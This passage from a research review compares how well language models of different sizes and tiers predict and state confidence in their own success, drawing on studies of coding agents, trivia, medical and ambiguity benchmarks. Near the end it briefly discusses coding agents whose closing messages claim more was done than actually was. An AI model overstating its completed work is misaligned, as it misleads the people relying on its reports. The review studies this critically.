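*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) later examined self-prediction more broadly, comparing six small and medium-sized models with three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Most of its nine evaluations measured conduct, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. One measured success, in the form of accuracy on multiple-choice questions in different academic subjects. For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar correlated a model's predictions with its actual rates.

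The frontier models had no detectable advantage in self-prediction. On the four evaluations used to compare tiers, their correlation was 0.02 higher than the other models' when the prompt merely described the situation. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so the frontier models could still have a modest advantage. When the models could read the actual questions, the correlations were 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the others. More capable models tended to predict themselves better from a description alone (a correlation of 0.48 between capability and accuracy of self-prediction), but with only 12 data points this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

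The study is evidence against the idea that stronger models are better at predicting their own success. Weak models could still be the most overconfident, because a correlation, like AUROC, does not depend on the overall level of the predictions.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B on individual questions, but worse at ranking seven kinds of multiple-choice task by how good it was at them.

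The most extreme overconfidence in these studies came from a frontier model. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to predict their success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro after reading the repository, but without running or changing anything. Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 99% chance of success on average but solved 22% of the tasks. This 77-point gap is nearly twice the largest gap for Qwen3.5-9B. However, the two gaps come from different benchmarks, and SWE-bench Pro is the one whose hidden tests often require names that the description leaves out.

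Gemini's predictions had an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. With 100 tasks, even the two higher figures are hard to distinguish from guessing. One prediction did identify a missing detail, in a task to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent estimated a 45% chance of success and listed not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, as its biggest risk. The setting already had a correct name, so the agent lacked knowledge rather than facing an open choice, but a model needs to recognize the same kind of uncertainty when a specification leaves a name open.

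### Do weaker models know less about themselves?

One explanation for the results from Qwen3.5-9B and Haiku 4.5 is poor self-monitoring, meaning that a weak model lacks the skill to recognize what it can't do. If so, its predictions of success should be too high, and it should be worse than a strong model at separating the tasks it will pass from those it will fail.

Haiku's predictions fit this explanation best. Haiku had already written its networks when it predicted their scores, and the rules allowed it to check its reasoning against the rows in the table. It still predicted good scores for networks that did worse than always outputting the average. The rising AUROC among the Claude models also fits this explanation.

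Other results count against it. Sonnet 5 was worse than Opus 5 at building networks but better at judging its own. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend in discrimination, and Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for frontier models. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that the reliability of self-assessment after answering stays largely stable as models get smaller. Poor self-monitoring in weak models also can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro was so overconfident.

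### Similar predictions with different pass rates

Weaker models may also have worse calibration scores because they pass less often. If all models state similarly high confidence, the weakest will have the largest gap between confidence and pass rate, even if it is no worse at predicting which of its answers will pass.

On the terminal tasks, the gaps between predicted and actual pass rates are close to what they would be if every model had made the same prediction. On TBLite, the three pass rates span 31 points, but the mean predictions span only 9. If every model had predicted the average of 81%, the gaps would have been 8 points for GLM-5.2, 26 for Tmax-9B and 39 for Qwen3.5-9B. The actual gaps were 13, 22 and 38. The match is weaker on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a shared prediction of 65% would have given gaps of 3, 34 and 43 points. The actual gaps were 15, 24 and 41, because GLM-5.2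 predicted more than the average and Tmax-9B less.

The shared number isn't fixed, however. Qwen3.5-9B's average prediction was 17 points lower on the harder benchmark, where its pass rate was 20 points lower. Its prediction for `mlflow-register` was also low, at 18%. Its predictions responded to difficulty but started from a level far too high for a model of its ability. The hard-easy effect found by Michael and colleagues appears here only in a mild form.

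Models may estimate how hard a task looks for a capable AI in general and then report that as their own chance of success. Blandfort and Pawar tested this. On the multiple-choice questions, a model's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.43 with its results, and its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.40. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.62. The researchers estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add little. Models did predict higher accuracy when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general.

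Kaddour and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all predicted the same outcome before starting for 87% of the tasks, if we count any estimate above 50% as a predicted pass. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Haiku and Opus also made similar predictions for one of the hand-written networks. Opus predicted a score between 0.65 and 0.85, and its network scored 0.90. Haiku predicted between 0.76 and 0.82 on the same data with the same network design, but its network was the one that scored −0.66.

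This explanation covers more of the results than poor self-monitoring does, but not all of them. If it were complete, the gap would shrink as pass rates rose in every family, but the GPT and Llama models didn't follow that pattern. Sonnet 5 must have expected some of its poor networks to score poorly, which it couldn't have done by making a generic prediction. The explanation also can't account for the differences that remained when Barkan and colleagues gave every model a 50% pass rate.

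The models' stated chances of success were too high, but the models seem to have acted sensibly on them. In the contract experiment, nearly all of a model's decisions were consistent with accepting when its estimate was above a certain threshold and declining when it was below.

If models predict success from how hard a task looks, they could correctly lower their predictions for difficult algorithms and still miss the risk from unspecified interface details. For example, a request for a user's recent orders looks easy whether or not it says what to do about an unknown user. None of these studies tested this, because none compared clear and ambiguous versions of the same task.

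### Differences in training

Developers may also differ in how they train their models to express doubt. This would explain why the trend appears among Claude models but not in the other two families, and why Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective about contracts while GPT-4.1 did not. It's also a plausible reason for Gemini 3 Pro's near-constant 99%, which Kaddour and colleagues describe as a reluctance to express uncertainty.

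Training could explain almost any pattern. Haiku 4.5 might be overconfident because it is small, because it is older than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, or because Anthropic trained it differently. The comparison of hand-written networks can't separate these possibilities.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and all four became better at predicting it. But the training also changed the behaviour, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. Self-prediction can therefore improve without a change in model size, though a single round of training on past results may not teach a model to judge accurately what it can do now.

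The comparison of Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B is the closest to a controlled test among the prediction studies, because one model is a further-trained version of the other. The extra training raised the pass rate by 13 points on TBLite and 10 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the average prediction fell by 3 and 7 points. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the higher pass rate. Leaving interface details unspecified would lower the pass rate again and could undo that improvement.

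## Confidence stated after answering or finishing a task

Before attempting a task, a model can base its confidence only on the task itself. Afterward, it can also use its own reasoning and result. If weak models used this extra information to detect their mistakes, the overconfidence that Qwen3.5-9B showed before the terminal tasks should shrink after them. Some weaker models remain far too confident after answering, but the pattern again differs between families. With coding agents, reviewing finished work can raise confidence without making it more accurate.

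### Nearly equal scores, unequal confidence

LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life-expectancy tables supply the true probability.

The test is useful for comparing model tiers because nearly all the models scored about the same, so differences in pass rate can't explain much of the difference in overconfidence. It also resembles the orders function in that a calibrated model has to report uncertainty it can't remove. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, because nobody can know when a particular person will die.

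The table pairs a weaker and a stronger model from each developer. The gap is stated confidence minus success rate, in percentage points.

| Developer | Weaker model: right, stated | Gap | Stronger model: right, stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3: 53.0%, 79.8% | 26.8 | Claude Sonnet 4: 54.0%, 49.8% | −4.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 53.8%, 63.6% | 9.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 53.8%, 53.4% | −0.4 |
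| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 54.5%, 59.8% | 5.3 | o3: 54.2%, 54.1% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 53.3%, 63.7% | 10.4 | R1: 54.4%, 57.2% | 2.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B: 48.4%, 59.9% | 11.5 | Llama 3.1 70B: 53.5%, 72.0% | 18.5 |

In four of the five pairs, the weaker model was more overconfident. In those four pairs, however, the study classes the weaker model as a chat model and the stronger one as a reasoning model, and Haiku 3 is also a generation older than Sonnet 4. In the fifth pair, two Llama chat models that differ mainly in size, the larger model was more overconfident. Reasoning may therefore matter more than tier here.

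Haiku 3's confidence hardly depended on the question. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew as the best achievable chance of success fell. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence fell in step with that chance. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, a coefficient of 1 means that confidence didn't respond at all. Haiku 3's coefficient was 0.996, Sonnet 4's was 0.327, and Sonnet 3.7's was 0.180. Averaged over all the models, stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where the true chance was 92.0%.

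LifeEval prints the margin in the question, but a specification that omits the rule for unknown users does not mark the omission. A model that ignores a printed margin therefore seems unlikely to lower its confidence when a rule is missing.

The other five question sets in the study include science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. Across all six, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. All the models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them.

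### Academic questions

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on multiple-choice questions. Each model picked an option, justified it in at most 30 words, and gave a probability from 1 to 100 that the option was correct. On 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard set of academic questions, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, while several other models were strongly overconfident.

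On 1,000 MMMU-Pro questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Even Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the model with the largest gap was right at most 40.4% of the time, which is in the lower part of the models' accuracy range of 27.2% to 63.5%. This fits the idea that weak models are the most overconfident, but as with the terminal tasks, low accuracy alone could account for much of the gap.

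Miscalibrated confidence can still help slightly when estimating a model's accuracy by checking only some of its answers. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's text answers into groups by stated confidence and sampled 200 in proportion to the size of each group. The typical error of the accuracy estimate was 2.46 points, while a plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points.

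Discrimination after answering follows tier only loosely. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an older and easier academic test, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. These are the AUROC values for the Claude models:

| Generation | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4.1 | not tested | 0.773 | 0.708 |
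| 4.5 | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| 4.6 | not tested | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 0.792 |

The three 4.5 models, which offer the cleanest comparison, rank in the expected order. But Haiku and Opus differ by only 0.031, and the Opus models made only about 75 to 85 errors each, so the difference could be due to chance. The order doesn't hold across generations, since Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models' scores don't closely follow tier either. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same (0.649 and 0.651), nano scored 0.582, and GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.793.

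A newer model's AUROC can rise because it states lower confidence in the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. To separate the two, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how its successor answered them. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors. On those it still got wrong, confidence fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, which is a real improvement in self-judgment, though 81.2% is still very high for wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B corrected 82.6% of its predecessor's 321 confident errors, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower, and it stated 90.8% confidence on 32 questions that it newly got wrong. Its AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

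These rankings are specific to the way Cacioli asked for confidence. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their discrimination on that test had no rank correlation with their AUROC on MMLU. How replies are processed can matter as much as how the question is asked. In the first version of the study, GPT-oss-120B appeared to have almost no discrimination (AUROC 0.530) because the software had failed to find a confidence value in 980 of its 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. Without those filled-in values, its AUROC was 0.800.

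### Confidence that identifies the model

Haiku 3's steady 80% on LifeEval suggests that a model's usual level of confidence may be a trait of the model and have little to do with the particular answer. Lee (2026) argues for this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers by hand to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Six models then had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence in each match. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was a casual one about ice hockey tickets, so the obvious age stereotypes were misleading.

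The first three columns of figures in the table come from sessions with no background information. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. The last column shows the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the task.

| Model | Right | Stated | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 points | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 points | −0.14 |
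| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 1 point | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 38 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 60 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 65 points | 0.02 |

Gemini and DeepSeek stated nearly the same confidence, although Gemini was right more than three times as often. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence had no detectable relation to which matches were right. It resembles the model that stated its overall pass rate on every task in the earlier scoring example. Lee concludes that stated confidence predicted which model had produced an answer far more reliably than whether the answer was correct.

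I would accept that conclusion for this task but be careful about extending it, because all 3,225 responses in the analysis concern the same three texts. A model given the same text dozens of times should state about the same confidence each time, so a narrow range is not a fault in itself. The negative correlations could also come from a single text. If a model states its highest confidence on the text about the hockey fan and always gets his age wrong, its confidence will be higher when it is wrong. The high level of confidence is harder to excuse, since DeepSeek stated 88% on a task where it was right less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

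After most sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek's explanations mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 cases, far more often than any other model's. In the passages Lee read, the word described the model's own reasoning. So a model can give a fluent account of a mistake once someone points it out, even if it had no doubt beforehand.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much harder attribution task. The model has to name the author of a single text, such as an anonymous peer review or a Reddit comment, without web access or a list of candidates. On recently published texts, Claude Fable 5.2 stated 17% confidence on average and was right 27% of the time. In the quarter of its answers where it stated 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, which implies a success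 rate of about 7% for the rest. Its stated confidence was much too low, but it separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average confidence of the five models but did very poorly on every kind of text. On reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, it named the right reviewer 5.4% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Fable 5.2. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% made up 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers, 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's, 3.3% of Gemini 4 Argon's and 5.1% of DeepSeek's.

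In both attribution studies, the best model understated its chances and the worst greatly overstated them. This would fit weaker models being more overconfident, but differences in training could also explain it, because the best models were both from Anthropic and the worst both from DeepSeek. A DeepSeek model was underconfident in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues: asked about its answers in a separate turn, it stated 78% and was right 91% of the time. The DeepSeek models tested on trivia and on the handwritten answers were different versions, but their stated confidence differed by about 10 points while their success rates differed by almost 70. A model whose stated confidence changes too little between tasks would appear underconfident on trivia and extremely overconfident on the handwritten answers.

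### What a finished patch adds

A coding agent's patch gives a reviewer more to examine than an answer that is just a letter or a name. Kaddour and colleagues had fresh agents review the finished patches for the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks used for the advance predictions, with and without an instruction to look for bugs first. The reviewers could read the changed repository.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
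|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Standard review: mean confidence | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Standard review: gap | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Bug-finding review: gap | about 26 points | about 40 points | about 20 points |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The gaps for the bug-finding review are estimates from the average drops in confidence that the paper reports for passing and failing patches.

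Gemini, the weakest coder of the three, was the most overconfident, as weak models often were when they made predictions in advance. But GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved the most tasks, was slightly more overconfident than Opus. All three are frontier models from different developers, so the study doesn't show how Haiku would have rated its own patches.

Seeing the finished patch didn't help any of the three models tell success from failure. GPT and Opus were more overconfident after seeing it than before starting. Gemini's confidence fell from 99% to 77%, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, but with 100 tasks, none of these declines is statistically significant on its own. The safest reading is that the patch added no measurable information.

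This makes sense if failing patches look nearly as good as passing ones. Suppose 30% of patches pass, and a reviewer finds 95% of the passing patches and 90% of the failing ones plausible. The chance that a plausible patch passes is then 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or 31%, so the reviewer should raise its confidence by only one percentage point, from 30%. Confidence of 73% would be justified only if no more than about 15% of the failing patches looked plausible. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers respond to surface plausibility and skip the more abstract question of how hard the task was.

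Review can justify only limited confidence when the specification leaves interface details open. A careful review of the orders function can rule out bugs, but it can't raise the 0.336 probability that the interface matches what the author wanted. After a perfect review, a calibrated strong model could raise its stated confidence from 32% to 34%, and a weak one from 20% to 34%. Confidence above 34% would mean that the model had mistaken tidy code for evidence of the author's wishes.

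The qutebrowser dark-mode task shows how this can happen. The agent that flagged the name of the Chromium setting as uncertain had predicted a 45% chance of success. The reviewer of the finished patch judged its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. A patch has to name the setting, and nothing in the finished code marks that name as a guess.

A different model may not be a much better reviewer. Overconfidence persisted in every combination of reviewer and model reviewed. The GPT reviewer rated GPT's patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, and the Gemini reviewer rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than Gemini's. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem with answers to the image questions. When GPT-5.5 judged other models' answers, it accepted 84.4% of the correct ones but also 40.2% of the wrong ones.

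### When looking back does help

Outside coding, models' confidence estimates often improve after they see the finished answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their chance of solving a problem, had them solve it step by step, then showed them the answer and asked again. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles. Each table cell gives the score before solving, followed by the score after.

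| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: ECE | 0.195, 0.194 | 0.071, 0.077 |
| Mathematics: ECE | 0.381, 0.315 | 0.188, 0.108 |
| Logic: ECE | 0.483, 0.286 | 0.341, 0.472 |
| Trivia: AUROC | 0.567, 0.606 | 0.656, 0.703 |
| Mathematics: AUROC | 0.719, 0.751 | 0.500, 0.791 |
| Logic: AUROC | 0.679, 0.690 | 0.767, 0.695 |

AUROC rose in five of the six comparisons, so the gains weren't just a shift in average confidence. The largest gain was Sonnet's on mathematics, where the confidence it stated before answering was no better than guessing. Calibration hardly changed on trivia. On logic puzzles, Sonnet's confidence was worse on both measures after it had solved them than before.

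Three differences could explain why Kale's results are more encouraging than those from coding agents. First, Kale's models made their initial estimate from the question alone, whereas the coding agents had already explored the repository and had less left to learn. Second, Kale's models reviewed their own step-by-step solutions, where a gap in the argument may be visible, while the patch reviewers saw the code but not the false starts behind it. Third, a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to check the answer, but the hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro sometimes require names that appear in neither the description nor the patch. A specification that leaves interface details open is closer to the coding tasks in this respect, so I expect reviewing finished work to help less there than in mathematics.

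### Doubt that falls on good and bad work alike

Seeing the history of its own work doesn't reliably help an agent predict success either. Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt. Opus's mean estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its true success rate was 27%. It went from overestimating by 31 points to underestimating by 10, so its mean estimate must have been about right at some point in the second half. But by then its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Opus had become doubtful about nearly everything, and its confidence fell more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A fresh Opus agent that saw only the finished patches estimated their chance of success at 61%.

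Instructing the model to find bugs works better, though the reason differs between models. GPT lowered its confidence by 11 points on passing patches and 12 points on failing ones. Anyone with past results could make this uniform shift without a second review, and such a correction brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. Gemini lowered its confidence by 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Opus by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two found some real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The bug-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

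One of the bug-finding reviewer's successes involved a patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch was supposed to add an identifier to search results, but it failed. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and stated 85% confidence in the patch. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still drop the identifier, and stated 25%.

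That was an error in carrying out a clear request. A reviewer told to find bugs looks for places where the code doesn't do what it should, and returning an empty list for an unknown user isn't a bug if the specification never mentions unknown users. The reviewer would need a different instruction, such as to list every choice in the code that the request doesn't settle and estimate how likely the author is to agree with each. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test such a prompt.

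In everyday use, people seldom ask a coding agent for a percentage and instead read a closing message that describes the work as done. Transcripts can show whether an agent claimed more than it did, but not whether it was calibrated, because a message such as "this should now work" gives no probability and there are usually no hidden tests to compare it with. The share of sessions with an exaggerated claim also depends on how often the agent fails. If 2 sessions in 100 contain such a claim, that is half of all failures for an agent that failed 4 times, but only 4% for an agent that failed 50 times. Interface details that the specification left open are even harder to find in transcripts, which may never show what the requester wanted.

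## Stated confidence across tiers when the task itself is ambiguous

No published study appears to have given several tiers of one model family the same specification that leaves interface details open and asked each tier how likely its code was to pass. So there is no direct evidence on whether Haiku, Sonnet and Opus would lower their confidence in the orders function by different amounts. The indirect evidence comes mostly from question-answering studies in which researchers removed information from the questions and recorded how models responded.

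Average stated confidence is a poor guide to how a model responds to ambiguity. If the average falls by 5 points when specifications have gaps, the model may have detected every gap and lowered its confidence by 5 points each time, or detected one gap in ten and lowered it by 50. A model can also detect a gap and leave its confidence unchanged, or lower it by much too little. Detecting the gap, lowering confidence and lowering it by the right amount are separate behaviours, and a model's tier may affect one but not another.

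### Medical questions with no right answer

The closest comparison of stronger and weaker models is by Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*. They gave five models 500 four-option medical exam questions and asked for an answer and a confidence level for each. They then replaced the right option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct.

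| Model | Original: right, stated | Right option removed: right, stated | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8%, 80.9% | 19.2%, 69.1% | −11.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 78.4%, 90.9% | 38.2%, 86.3% | −4.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6%, 90.1% | 36.8%, 87.1% | −3.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0%, 90.8% | 15.6%, 97.0% | +6.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8%, 98.7% | 23.8%, 99.8% | +1.1 points |

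GPT-5 lowered its confidence the most, by 12 points, but its success rate fell by 64 points. The two small open-weight models became more confident. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini offer the cleanest comparison of tiers because they share a family and a generation. They chose "insufficient information" about equally often and lowered their confidence by similar amounts.

GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o, but it stated high confidence in a far smaller share of its wrong answers. It gave more than 80% confidence in about 23% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

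The averages are hard to interpret because a model that correctly picks "insufficient information" has good reason to be confident. Also, unlike the orders request, the medical question is still complete, and someone who knows the answer can see that it isn't listed.

In another condition, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings without changing the questions or options. The strongest warning said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Stated confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points. They count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but nothing was missing from the questions and accuracy barely changed, so a calibrated model's stated confidence should have barely changed too. The result still suggests that a general warning in a coding prompt would have little effect on stated confidence.

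An informal benchmark on bird taxonomy covers Anthropic's tiers more fully. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each gave low, middle and high estimates of the size of bird groups, some undisputed and some contested among specialists. Sonnet 5 had the best probability score on the undisputed groups, while Opus made its gains on the disputed ones. GPT-4o was the best calibrated by ECE, but only because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy. The benchmark's 54 questions per model are too few to separate the strongest models, and its author estimated that telling Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000. The questions were also clear, even where specialists dispute the answers.

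A student project came closer to testing ambiguous wording, but it gave its thirty deliberately ambiguous college mathematics questions to only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's confidence fell on the moderately hard questions and rose again to 84% on the hardest, where its accuracy was 45%. The project likens this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves, but that effect concerns differences in skill, and the project varied only the questions. It also did not test clear versions of the questions for comparison, so the overconfidence could come from difficulty alone.

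### Noticing the gap

Models seem to have more information about ambiguity than their answers show. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) recorded models' internal activity on ambiguous sentences and on rewrites with only one meaning. They took the average difference between the two and added it to the activity while the model was judging whether a sentence was ambiguous. This shifted the judgment towards "ambiguous", and the shift was larger for sentences that were ambiguous. The effect was weak and could cause false alarms. For example, a question about the birth year of the current Dalai Lama was judged "slightly ambiguous", although "current" makes clear who is meant.

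The seven models ranged from about 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and behaved in broadly similar ways, so even small models may have some internal signal of ambiguity. Using that signal in training improved calibration, though the study mainly measured confidence by token probabilities. Similarly, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty scores helped predict errors for every model it tested, so the scores alone evidently did not fully capture that information.

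*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognize many ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely asked for clarification when simply told to answer. The Claude models asked most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given related passages. Coding agents usually have a whole repository as context, which might likewise make an ambiguous request seem clear.

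In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) saw clarification requests far more often. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without naming the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. This share varied little between models, from 31.7% to 35.9%, but the five models are not tiers of one family.

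In *Why Don't You Know?*, by contrast, models almost never asked. That study also removed key information from its 539 questions, but it rejected any that became too generic and kept at least one concrete detail in each. The size of the difference is hard to explain from two sets of models, but an unexplained "this chief" is probably easier for models to notice than the missing information in the orders request, which has no such clue.

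When coding agents miss a gap in a specification, they tend to miss it consistently. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four frontier models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% passed. When a model repeatedly failed a task without any sign of trouble, its patches were similar because it had arrived at the same wrong fix each time. All four models failed eight of the tasks. Strong models can share a misreading, as the six agents in the Texas exercise did when they all allowed a zero-cost request.

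The clarification experiments described earlier are still the best evidence on whether stronger models notice ambiguity more often. Sonnet 4 asked about far more of the vague requests than Haiku 3.5 did, but the pattern didn't hold outside the Claude family.

### Lowering the number

A model can express doubt in words and still give a confident number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short logic stories. In a typical one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. Each of the 300 uncertain stories lacked a fact that would have settled the answer, like a specification with one missing rule.

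The researchers asked the model to answer in three formats. They found 20 internal features that push the model towards words such as "might", and tripled the strength of these features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Response format | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by boosting the features |
|---|---|---|
| A verb such as "is" or "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
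| A confidence score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Only a score of 5 counted as certain, so the model could have avoided the error by answering 4. It gave 5 almost regardless of the story, and a boost that changed nearly all the verbs barely changed the scores. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked for the score before the model had given any answer, and a 5 could mean that the model was sure nobody could tell where the pencil was. The study tested only one small model, with reasoning turned off, so it can't show whether a larger Qwen model would use the scale better.

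If other weak models behave like this, researchers who request only a percentage will wrongly conclude that the models missed gaps they had detected. Using the prompt suggested earlier, which also includes a request for a list of unsettled choices, would distinguish gaps the models missed from gaps they detected but did not reflect in the percentage.

Models' unprompted wording doesn't track the risk of error well either. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject of a question, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might" 22% of the time for complete questions and 27% for incomplete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedging in right answers rose from 8% to 16%. Together, these figures imply that hedging rose from about 14% to 22% of all answers, but the extra hedging did little to identify the wrong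 ones. The models mentioned the missing context, or said which person or thing they had assumed, in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

The models differed more in how often they hedged than in how often they asked for clarification. Across both kinds of question, Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Gemma 3 27B hedged 19%. The two models are close in size but a generation apart, so changes in training probably contribute to the difference.

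*Why Don't You Know?* provides the most relevant comparison of numerical confidence. It scored how well confidence identifies the answers to reject, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. On clear questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, compared with 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers mixed in ambiguous questions and counted any answer to those as wrong, the average over all five models fell from 0.611 to 0.422.

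The paper singles out Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but not GPT-4.1, for handling the ambiguous questions well. For those two models, stated confidence beat every other method of measuring uncertainty. This compares methods within each model, so GPT-4.1 could still have scored higher. But the result gives no reason to assume that a model whose stated confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge will also state lower confidence when a request is ambiguous.

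### Lowering it by the right amount

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, give the clearest definition of the right amount. They show a model the same problem with different pieces of evidence and require its confidence to change by as much as its chance of success. They also prove that a model's squared error, measured against its true chance of success, splits into two parts:

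error = error in each problem's average + error in the changes between versions of the problem

The orders function shows why both parts matter. The strong model's true chances are 95% with the complete specification and 32% with the open one. If it states 63.5% both times, its average is exactly right, and the whole error of 0.099 comes from the missing change in confidence. If it states 80% and then 17%, it lowers its confidence by the right 63 points. It is still 15 points too low on each version, but the error is only 0.023. A calibration score that combines both versions could favour a model that states the same confidence for each.

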